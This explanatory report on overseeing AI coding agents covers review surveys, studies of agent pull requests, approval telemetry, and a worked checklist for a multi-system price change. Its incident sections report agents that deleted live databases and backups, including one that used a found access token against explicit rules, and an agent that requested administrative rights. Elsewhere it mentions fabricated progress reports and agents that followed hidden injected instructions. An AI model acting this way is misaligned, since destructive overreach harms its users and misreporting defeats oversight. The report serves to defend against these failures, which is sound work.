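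In the same survey that produced the 47% figure, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it, so many of the agents' reviews must be in addition to human ones. But the human reviews are often shallow. When asked how well they understand what they review, 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests.

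Reviewers also lack the information to catch coordination failures. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system, and 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look. Half said each developer opens at least 25% more pull requests than before AI tools, and 67% said pull requests have become larger.

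Few organisations measure whether their reviews work. About 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach customers, while 30% said it tracks how many tokens its AI tools use.

CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report and gains if managers see review as a bottleneck. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, has a similar interest, and says it recruited some of its survey's respondents from its own user community. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* reports that 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48% always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). An earlier LeadDev report found that 57% of organisations require people to review all AI-written code.

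These figures can all be accurate, because a developer may commit code without checking it and leave that to a colleague who reviews it before the merge. That works only if the colleague knows that nobody has checked the code yet.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

Records in public code repositories don't depend on anyone's memory. Researchers mostly use AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). Two studies have used AIDev pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 to follow code after it was merged. Current agents are much stronger than those of that period.

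Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for pull requests that repaired a merged one within 30 days. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, looked for reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) within 90 days. The table shows both papers' results, with merge rates calculated from Kraishan's counts.

| Author of the pull request | Merged | Fix within 30 days | Revert within 90 days |
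|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Devin | 54% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Cursor | 65% | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| People | 76% | 2.3% | 11.5% |

The merge rate is a poor measure of whether the work was right. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 353 rejected agent pull requests. The agent had clearly failed in 35.7% of them, for example because tests failed. Another 31.2% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33.1% left too little evidence to tell. Acceptance also depends on who submits the pull request. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study, from before coding agents existed, in which an author's earlier contact with a project raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

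Later repairs are better evidence. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first counted a merged agent pull request as needing a fix if another pull request labelled "fix" edited one of the same files within 30 days. By that measure, 22.9% needed one. They then had Claude Opus 4.8 judge whether each candidate fix repaired the earlier change, and the rate fell to 4.5%. One of the researchers checked a sample of the fixes that the model had confirmed and found that 90% were correct. An operator who counted all later fixes to the same files would have overestimated the share needing repair about fivefold.

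The table's fix rate for people covers a shorter period, when the agents' rate was 3.7%. Within the same repositories, the odds that a merged pull request needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39. About 70% of the fixes to agents' work came from the same agent.

Part of that gap may come from the dataset. AIDev contains only a sample of people's pull requests, so the study probably missed more fixes by people than by agents. People write 89% of the fixes to human work, so these omissions would make human work look more reliable than it is. The method also misses many coordination failures, because it counts only fixes that edit a file the original change also edited. If an agent put 24 in the billing file and someone later changed the billing program to read pounds instead of pence, the study would not count that fix.

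Codex has both the highest fix rate in the table and the lowest revert rate, which is odd if both columns measure bad work. Kraishan searched for commits that touched the pull request's most-changed file and had messages that looked like reverts. Some of those commits probably undid other changes to the same file, which would explain why the revert rate for human work is five times its fix rate. Most of the agent pull requests also came from repositories outside the human comparison group, whereas Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents and people within the same repositories. Kraishan adds that users choose which agent gets which task, so an agent may look reliable because it gets easy work. The records suggest that agents' merged work in 2025 needed repair somewhat more often than people's, but they can't be used to rank the agents.

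### Large changes and missing reviews

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues in which larger pull requests were less likely to be merged for every agent studied. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds consistently high merge rates for narrowly scoped work, such as documentation, and lower or less stable rates for work that requires extensive context.

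Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a similar pattern after the merge. Within a repository, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. Most other signs visible to a reviewer at the time of the merge barely helped predict fixes. These findings fit the idea that errors multiply with the number of connections between parts, but none of the studies counted those connections. A large change also gives reviewers more to object to, and many commits may mean that the agent struggled.

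How often people review agents' work depends on when researchers look and what they count. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) draws on the full histories of a set of public repositories. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share without human review had fallen to nearly 14%, the usual rate for human work. Another study it cites found the opposite trend in individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time.

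In the data that Agarwal and colleagues collected, 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who had started the agent. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The developer is a useful reviewer because they know what the request meant, but they may share its mistakes.

### What users approve and when they interrupt

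Companies that sell agents also collect telemetry, the usage data that a program sends to its maker. Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent, originally asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for a whole task.

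A 97% approval rate could be right if nearly all the actions were safe. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research vendor replace one request with an obviously dangerous command in sessions with 1,053 paid testers. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic check called auto mode, in which a model judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may do better on their own projects. The decline over a session is still a strong reason not to rely on dozens of approvals.

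In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

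People seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and those with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Yet the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. But people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

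Users most often interrupted Claude to supply technical context or a correction (32% of cases), but interruptions don't measure how many errors users missed. Claude also stops to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the tool calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a job with 500 tool calls would contain about four irreversible actions, few enough for a person to check each one carefully. The estimate relies on Claude's judgments of individual tool calls, made without seeing the rest of the job, and covers only one company's models.

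### What 30,000 merged changes a day can show

Anthropic's software development shows how much work reviewers may soon face. Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged an average of about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The company replaced Git because it could not handle the volume.

The two figures may not be directly comparable, because the September figure looks more like the busiest day than an average. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 changes a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The increase from May is still very large. At ten minutes per change, human review of 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or a full working day for 625 people.

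The count doesn't measure quality. A change that breaks something and the change that repairs it add two to the total, as would a single task that an agent split into two changes. Lee (2026) also notes in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* that a rise in merged changes doesn't show how much human effort went into them. Lee sells software that tracks such effort, but the point is sound. Anthropic is also an unusual case, because it makes the agents and its staff know them well.

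### Agents that deleted live systems

Incident reports show how errors cause damage, but not how often, because people publish the dramatic cases and nobody counts the similar jobs that went well. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did harm without any attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and the list doesn't include the total number of jobs. In the cases below, an agent was wrong about which system it was working on or what its access allowed.

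**DataTalks.Club.** In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service. He used Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written description. He describes the plan in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, posted under the name alexeyondata. The new site would share its setup with DataTalks.Club, a teaching site he also ran, although Claude had advised against this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*.

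Fortune (2026) reports that a small setup mistake on a new laptop left the software unable to distinguish the live system from resources that were safe to delete. Claude then ran a Terraform command that was supposed to clean up duplicates but instead deleted the live system for both sites, including 2.5 years of course records and the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon support helped restore the data within about a day.

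Terraform can list what a command will delete before deleting it. Comparing that list with the list of duplicates would have revealed a database that should not have been on it. A backup that the command could not delete would have limited the damage. Grigorev takes responsibility for the failure in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, which also covers why limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

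PocketOS makes software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent had trouble logging in during a routine task, so it searched the local files and found an access token, a kind of stored password. It used the token to delete a storage volume holding the live database and its backups at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

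Crane's staff had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, says they did not know it could also delete data. Railway's Abdelwahab explains that users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume through the website, but a deletion through Railway's programming interface took effect at once. Crane had given the agent explicit rules against destructive actions, and it later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying. A written rule is therefore weak protection when the agent can obtain a token that lets it break the rule.

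According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding customers' reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions, however they were made. Nobody had tested what the token allowed, and no check confirmed which volume the agent was about to delete or that anyone wanted it deleted.

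Prisma, which makes database tools, describes an agent that deleted 87 tables after being asked to change one field. A settings file pointed to the live database, and no part of the tool checked this. When a warning stopped such a command, the error message included the option that would override it, and agents tend to follow such hints. Prisma has since stopped offering resets of this kind. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (roughly, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July 2026 a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a similar mistake when it took a live system for a test system, and that backups saved only part of the data.

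Here a short program could have prevented the loss by comparing the database's address with a list of live systems before any destructive command ran. The check has to run outside the agent, because an agent that mistakes a live system for a test system has no reason to run it.

These were mostly coordination failures. The models could have read an address or a list of resources correctly if asked. The commands worked as designed, so testing them would have found nothing wrong. An end-state check would have revealed each loss immediately, but the data would already have been gone. For destructive steps, the operator needs a precondition, a statement that must be true before the step runs, such as "this is the test copy" or "a backup exists elsewhere".

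Such losses can happen outside software too. In October 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described an agent that had access to a production company's server and reportedly erased a finished season. Operators in any field can ask what an agent could delete if it mistook one location for another.

### The case against reading everything

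Conor Bronsdon, who hosts a podcast about AI, no longer reads the code his agents write. In *My Robot Army* (Bronsdon, 2026), he argues that people who read their agents' code slow down both themselves and the agents. He defines the task and its limits, and an agent makes the change and runs automatic tests. Models from other families then review the change. A lead model verifies their findings, reruns every check on the exact final version and decides whether the change is ready. Bronsdon questions the lead model about exceptions and makes the decisions that need human judgement. He would still have people read code for critical or life-threatening systems.

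His argument is strongest when reviewers would otherwise only pretend to read the changes. Reviewers who face more changes than they can absorb will skim, and may then feel more confident in the work than they should.

Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026) describes a customer using an agent to document old business software written in COBOL. The customer chose one of 150 modules because it was fairly self-contained, and in five minutes the agent wrote more than 2,500 words explaining what the module did. The customer's experts read the first 10 to 20 lines, found them correct and said the document looked good. But the parts that are easy to check are usually easy for the model to get right, so those lines were little evidence about the rest. Documents of the same length for all 150 modules would give the experts about 375,000 words to check.

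The article recommends having the experts confirm or correct each business rule in a list that the agent extracted. This takes about as long as reading the document, but it leaves a record of what someone checked. The list omits any rule the agent missed, so the article also recommends a program that checks whether the document covers the whole module, and tests that compare the documented behaviour with the real system's. Experts also have to read the list carefully, since programmers in a study by Kaufman and colleagues recognised only about half of the incorrect postconditions they saw.

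### The case for continuing to read

Agarwal and colleagues collected the opposing arguments from thousands of blog posts and online discussions. One argument is that developers who read a change carefully not only find errors but also learn how the system works, so they can repair it later. If nobody reads the code, the team builds up what some developers call comprehension debt, a growing gap between what the system does and what anyone understands. The gap widens because people who understand less of the system become worse at reviewing the next change.

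Responsibility is the other main concern. As one developer put it, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". LeadDev's respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes code, another reviews it and a system merges it automatically. About 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it. If a firm assigns responsibility without making anyone read the code, the person responsible may be unable to explain a failure, or to fix one that the agents can't.

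Bronsdon's method can produce good evidence about a change and still leave nobody who understands the system. A policy of reading everything preserves that understanding only if people read closely, and the LeadDev survey suggests that many don't.

### What the records can settle

None of these records compares later defects in code that people read with defects in similar code that nobody read. The fall in unreviewed pull requests shows that public projects had moved toward human review by early 2026, but not that the reviews caught more errors. A follow-up of 30 or 90 days is also too short to measure a loss of understanding, which might matter only when something breaks a year later. Agarwal and colleagues present their account as a theory for others to test.

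The evidence against asking users to approve every small action is much stronger. Users accept nearly all such requests, and in Anthropic's experiment they missed most of the dangerous ones. They object to plans far more often. An operator with limited time should therefore spend it reviewing the plan, the irreversible steps and the changes that could do the most damage.

The two sides disagree less about those changes than their slogans suggest. Bronsdon makes an exception for critical systems. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. But he said an engineer who owns the area should review changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure and shared interfaces. By that standard, someone who knows the billing system should read the full change to the billing file, however many tests it has passed. Comparing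 the finance spreadsheet with the reference record may be enough.

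## A worked example: checks for one task across five systems

On 1 March, the firm in the price example will raise the price for its 4,200 monthly subscribers from £20 to £24, while its 800 annual subscribers keep their current price until they renew. The operator can choose most of the checks before the agent starts, and some work only if the operator sets them up by then.

### Settling the request

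The operator first asks the finance director what "£24" means and learns that the price includes tax. The operator then searches the firm's systems for the old price to check whether the list of five places is complete.

Next, the operator writes a reference record, the one authoritative source for the change. It gives the price as 2,400 pence including tax and the start as midnight in London on 1 March, and it limits the change to monthly subscribers. Stating the unit and the time zone prevents two common mistakes in copying between systems. The finance director approves the record, and the agent can read it but not edit it. If the director later moves the start date, the record gets a new version number and the agent must read it again before its next edit. Microsoft's *Saga distributed transactions pattern*, a guide to changes that span several systems, similarly recommends rereading a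 value before updating it, and stopping and restarting if it has changed.

The operator also lists the dependencies. Checkout reads the database table, and the billing program reads the billing file. The notice must agree with both and reach customers before the first £24 charge. The finance spreadsheet needs only the price and the start month.

The agent's brief should also explain the purpose of the job. Anthropic finds that Claude Fable 5 tends to perform better when it knows the reason for a request. If the agent knows that customers must hear about the new price before they pay it, it has reason to question a billing date that falls before the notice.

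### Acceptance conditions

Acceptance conditions are the postconditions for the whole job. The operator writes them before seeing any of the agent's work, so a plausible result can't influence them.

| Condition | Where the operator looks |
|---|---|
| All five places show the same price and date as the reference record | Each of the five systems |
| A monthly subscriber's invoice is £20 on 15 February and £24 on 15 March | The billing program, run on test dates |
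| No annual subscriber's price changes before renewal | Test invoices for all 800 |
| Each customer received exactly one notice | The email service's delivery log and a few test inboxes |
| Everyone who will pay £24 received the notice first | The delivery log, compared with the list of planned charges |
| Nothing else changed | The change history of each system |

A program can count or compare nearly everything in this table. A condition such as "the price change is complete" would leave the checker to decide what "complete" means.

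*Agentic Transaction* (2026) extends this idea by treating an agent's whole run as one unit that takes effect only if the task's conditions hold. Otherwise, the system reverses the run's effects or compensates for them. The firm can do this for four of its five edits, but the fifth is an email, which it can't take back.

### Marking the irreversible steps

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions in advance by whether the operator can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. For the price change, the operator also notes what happens if an action runs twice.

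| Action | If it runs twice | Planned undo |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule £24 in the database | No further change | Delete the scheduled price |
| Schedule £24 in the billing file | No further change | Delete the scheduled entry |
| Change the price on the web page | No further change | Change the price text back |
| Update the finance spreadsheet | No further change if the agent sets £24, wrong if it adds £4 | Set the price back to £20 |
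| Send the notice | A second email | None, only a correction |
| Charge customers on 1 March | A second charge | A refund, which only partly reverses it |

This table also determines the order of the work. Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems*, argue that an irreversible step must come last, and that a job with several irreversible steps should be split so that each new job ends with one of them. The operator therefore splits the price change into two jobs. The January job makes the four reversible edits and ends with the notice. The March job is the billing run, which ends with the charges.

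### Limits, a trial copy and one approval

The agent's account lets it edit one database row, one billing file, one web page and one spreadsheet. It can draft the notice but not send it, and it can't delete anything else. The operator sets these limits in the systems themselves, because written rules against destructive actions didn't stop the PocketOS agent from deleting a live database.

The agent shouldn't choose its own permissions. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

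If the agent passes part of the job to another agent, the second agent should get only the access its part requires. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that enforces this from outside the model. Each agent holds a grant that lists the data it may use, what it may do with the data and where it may send the results. An agent can pass on a narrower grant but never a wider one, and cancelling a grant also cancels every grant that came from it. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read, one open model tried to follow them in 42 of 45 runs and another in 44 of 45, but the program blocked every attempt.

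Permission limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its work correct. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that such limits can't stop a leak through a channel that the agent is allowed to use and outsiders can see. Similarly, an agent with permission to edit the billing file can still wrongly enter 1 February.

The agent therefore does the whole job on a copy first. The copy includes all five systems, an email service that stores messages without delivering them, and a payment service in test mode. It has its own addresses and passwords, so an agent that mistakes the live system for the copy can't access the live system. The operator can set the copy's clock to February and then to March, produce all 5,000 invoices for each month, and compare them with the acceptance conditions.

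When the copy passes, applying its exact changes to the live systems is safer than asking the agent to do the job again there, because the second run may differ from the first. Before applying them, the operator should confirm that nobody has edited the live versions in the meantime. Adobe divides the work similarly for its pricing and promotional pages, which cover more than 90 countries and 30 languages. According to Anthropic, agents build and verify the pages, and engineers review the finished pull requests.

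A copy can't reveal everything. It won't show which real addresses reject the notice or which customers' cards have expired.

The work stops for a person's approval once, just before the notice goes out. The approver sees the final text, the number of recipients, the reference record and the result of each acceptance check on one page. According to CyberScoop, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by cybersecurity agencies in five countries, requires a person to approve high-impact actions and advises that the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

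The operator can build this rule into the email tool, so that it sends only with an approval for the current version of the reference record. An instruction to the agent is still useful for unexpected situations. Under Anthropic's suggested wording, the agent pauses only for destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide.

### Repeating an action safely

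An action is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. For web requests, Jena writes in a draft internet standard that several identical requests should have the same intended effect on the server as one. Setting a price to £24 is idempotent by nature, but charging a customer is not.

Suppose the billing program charges a customer £24 on 1 March. The payment goes through, but the program gets a timeout and tries again, so the customer pays £48.

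An idempotency key prevents this. If the billing program labels both attempts "customer 1204, March charge", the payment company returns the first attempt's result for the second and doesn't charge the customer again. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes this behavior. Stripe returns an error if the repeated request has the same key but a different amount.

Stripe may remove an idempotency key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treats a repeated request as new. A billing run that stops on Friday and resumes on Monday could therefore charge people twice unless it first looks up who has paid. Stripe also saves failures, so repeating a request with the same key after a server error returns the same error.

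*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how much recovery depends on the outside service. It ran agents through office and software workflows, with and without a fault in which an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost. In five workflows where nothing blocked repeated actions, agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in all 400 trials. In a subscription renewal where the service recognised idempotency keys, adding them raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%.

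But only three of the 12 services in the test recognised keys. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, agents that attached keys recovered in 33% of the runs where they could do the task without a fault. When the researchers made all 12 services recognise keys, the rate rose to 97%. The operator should therefore ask the email and payment companies whether their services recognise keys before the job starts.

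If a service doesn't recognise keys, Stonebraker and colleagues suggest recording the value before the change and reading it again after a timeout. If the value is new, the change went through. If it is still the old value, the program can try again, and if it is anything else, a person has to investigate. Zhu, Chen and colleagues warn in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) that even when the old value is still there, the original request may be in progress and take effect later. Trying again could then repeat the action, which is harmless for setting a price but not for sending an email.

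### Undoing a half-finished change

A compensating action is a planned undo for a step that has already taken effect. The idea comes from databases, where long transactions hold on to resources and delay shorter ones. To avoid this, *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, called a saga. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions run to amend the partial result.

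Suppose the operator has applied the changes to the live database, billing file and web page, and a final test invoice then shows £24 for an annual subscriber. The notice hasn't gone out, so the operator can run the planned undo for each step. This returns the web page to £20 and removes the scheduled prices from the billing file and the database. Customers have paid nothing extra, and the operator can look for the fault.

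An hour earlier, however, an employee added a spring offer to the web page. Restoring a saved copy of the page would delete the offer, so the compensating action changes only the price text. Stonebraker and colleagues give a similar example about stock. If a second customer has reserved an item since the failed order began, resetting the stock count to its old value would erase that reservation, while adding back one item preserves it.

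An undo can fail too. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern* advises recording the undo's progress and making each step idempotent, so that the system can resume and repeat steps safely. "Delete the scheduled price of £24" is safe to repeat, but repeating "subtract £4" would lower the price again.

The operator should write the undo steps in advance and try them on the copy. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system, SagaLLM, for relying on a language model to work out which action reverses each step, because the model may invent one. Many agent systems have no undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over time, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

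Recovery is hardest when a fault interrupts a change with several parts. In four such workflows in UndoBench, neither plain retries nor idempotency keys led to any successful recoveries. Checking the state before retrying worked in 26% of runs, all in one cloud workflow where the agent could see which part was already in place and continue from there. In a Git workflow, the agent could see that a leftover lock file was blocking it but had no permitted way to fix the problem.

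Zhu and colleagues had some success using a planning program to guide recovery. When the program recommended each next step, two models reached a verified safe finish in 30 of 58 test runs, compared with 9 when they had the same evidence but no recommendation. However, the program knew every way the simulated services might behave, which a firm rarely does.

A failed step doesn't always justify undoing everything. If a colleague has the finance spreadsheet open and locked, the agent can wait and try again. In Microsoft's example, a traveller whose hotel is full would probably rather book another hotel than lose the flights, but the traveller should make that choice.

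Once customers have read that they will pay £24, returning the database to £20 would make the notice false. Microsoft's saga guide calls a step like sending the notice a pivot, the point of no return. Any steps after it must be safe to repeat until they succeed, so the operator finishes and checks all four reversible edits before sending the notice.

### Checking the finished work

After the live edits, a short program reads the price, date and customer group directly from each system. It loads the web page as a visitor would, since a stored copy of the old page might still be on display. The agent must not be able to edit this program. It converts everything to pence and London time and prints one row for each place:

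| Place | Price in pence | Start | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference record | 2,400 | 1 March | Monthly |
| Database table | 2,400 | 1 March | Monthly |
| Billing file | 2,400 | **1 February** | Monthly |
| Web page | 2,400 | 1 March | Monthly |
| Customer notice | 2,400 | 1 March | Monthly |
| Finance spreadsheet | 2,400 | March | Monthly |

Reading down a column compares all ten pairs of places at once, and here it makes the wrong date in the billing file obvious. Some pairs also need their contents compared. For example, the list of people who will receive the notice must include all 4,200 people whom the billing program will charge £24.

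The operator then checks that the list of changes in each system contains only the planned edits. Agents sometimes do extra work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 can occasionally draft an email nobody requested or create backup copies of code. Such additions may be harmless, but a changed test or a new user account needs an explanation.

The operator takes this list from the systems' records, not from the agent. According to TechInformed, the joint guidance on agentic AI also recommends independent monitoring to cross-check agents' reports and system logs.

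After the notice goes out, the operator has to check the history as well as the final state, because a correct final state can hide an extra irreversible action, as Zhu and colleagues point out. The program has to count the messages sent to each customer, since a total of 5,000 could include two messages to one customer and none to another.

Finally, the agent must report, under separate headings, what it changed and verified, what it changed but couldn't verify, what it skipped, what blocked it, and what it assumed. In a good report, the agent might write that it updated all four places but couldn't load the public web page, and that it assumed "annual subscribers" included people on free trials. Anthropic recommends instructing the agent to audit each claim against a tool result, which nearly eliminated fabricated progress reports in its tests. The operator still compares the report with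 the errors in the trace.

### Releasing to a few customers first

A staged release gives a change to a small group before everyone else. The email service first sends the notice to 50 subscribers, including a few employees with accounts. The operator waits a day, checks for rejected messages and confused replies, and then releases the notices to the other 4,950. The second batch must leave out the first 50, which is another reason to give each subscriber's notice its own idempotency key.

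On 1 March, the billing program charges 100 randomly chosen monthly subscribers and stops. Another program compares each charge with the expected £24. If a fault affects 5% of customers, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one of the 100 will have it. If it affects only 1%, the chance is 63%, so a small release can easily miss rare faults.

Starting with 100 customers also limits the damage. If a fault overcharged everyone and each refund cost £2 to handle, the firm would spend £200 handling refunds for the first 100 customers, compared with £8,400 for all 4,200.

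The operator should decide in advance what will stop the release. For charges, one unexplained error is enough. Once all the payments have gone through, they should total £100,800, although the total could still be right if errors cancel out. A day or two of monitoring won't cover annual subscribers, who renew in the summer, so the operator schedules another check for the first renewals.

### Sampling thousands of items

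A program can check every price and date, so the operator only needs to sample work that a person has to read. Suppose the agent has written a personal opening paragraph for each of the 5,000 notices, and the operator has time to read 300.

If 1% of the paragraphs were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. An operator who finds no errors in 300 can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut, gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of items checked. One error in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

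A limit of 1% still allows 50 wrong notices. The operator would have to read roughly 3,000 notices to show that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong.

The calculation also assumes that the sample does not miss clusters of errors. For example, the agent might write the paragraphs in 50 batches of 100 and lose an instruction during five of the batches, so that 10% of the paragraphs are wrong. If the operator reads three whole batches, there is a 72% chance that all 300 paragraphs will be correct. The operator should instead draw individual paragraphs at random from the full list.

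Even a random sample can miss a small group. If the agent got all 40 customers in New York wrong, 300 random paragraphs would include none of theirs about 8% of the time. Reading a few extra paragraphs from each country, plan and batch reduces this risk.

Errors that the reviewer misses also weaken the result. If the reviewer notices only half of the errors, a clean sample of 300 supports an upper limit of about 2% on the error rate, rather than 1%.

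### The cheapest check for each failure

For each form of coordination failure in the price change, the table lists the easiest check that would catch it. Most of these checks take a few minutes or a short program.

| Failure | Example | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|
| Stale information | The agent enters 1 March after the date has moved to 1 April | Compare each place with the current reference record |
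| Lost information | The exemption for annual subscribers disappears from a summary | Produce a test invoice for one annual subscriber |
| Mismatched assumptions | The agent writes 24 in a file that holds pence | Run the real billing program with the real file |
| Information received but not used | The agent reads the exemption but leaves it out of the notice | Ask a reviewer whether the notice states the exemption |
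| Skipped step | The web page still shows £20 | Search every system for the old price |
| Duplicated action | A customer receives two notices | Count the messages for each customer |
| Conflicting edits | The agent's copy of the web page erases the spring offer | Read the list of changes before publishing |
| Wrong system | The agent edits the live billing file during the trial | Check the system's address before every edit |
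| Misleading report | The agent says it finished, but one edit failed | Compare the report with the errors in the trace |

### When the work is reversible and low in stakes

If the agent only has to update the price in 40 internal help pages, and the firm can restore any earlier version of a page, most of this plan would cost more than the errors it prevents. The operator can do without the copy, the approval and the staged release. It is enough to search for pages that still show £20 and to check a list of changed pages for any that should not have changed. By the cost rule for delegation, the operator should add another check only if the errors it would catch cost more than running it.

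The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends introducing agents gradually and limiting them to low-risk tasks. It also suggests looking for lower-risk alternatives to agents for repetitive work. Here, the firm could have all 40 pages display the price straight from the reference record. The next price change would then need one edit, with no copies to compare.

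### When there is no testable right answer

Suppose the finance director asks the agent whether the firm should charge £24 or £26. A program can check many of the facts behind the recommendation, such as the number of subscribers and how many cancelled after the last price increase, but it can't check the recommendation itself. The operator asks the agent for a source for each figure and a list of its assumptions, then has someone who knows the customers judge the argument.

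That person uses the acceptance conditions to check whether the recommendation covers both prices and states how many cancellations would make £26 the worse choice. Running the agent several times can show whether its advice is consistent, but not whether it is right.

The staged release then provides the most direct evidence. The firm can offer £26 to a small random share of new customers and £24 to the rest, and compare how many in each group subscribe and how many are still paying three months later.
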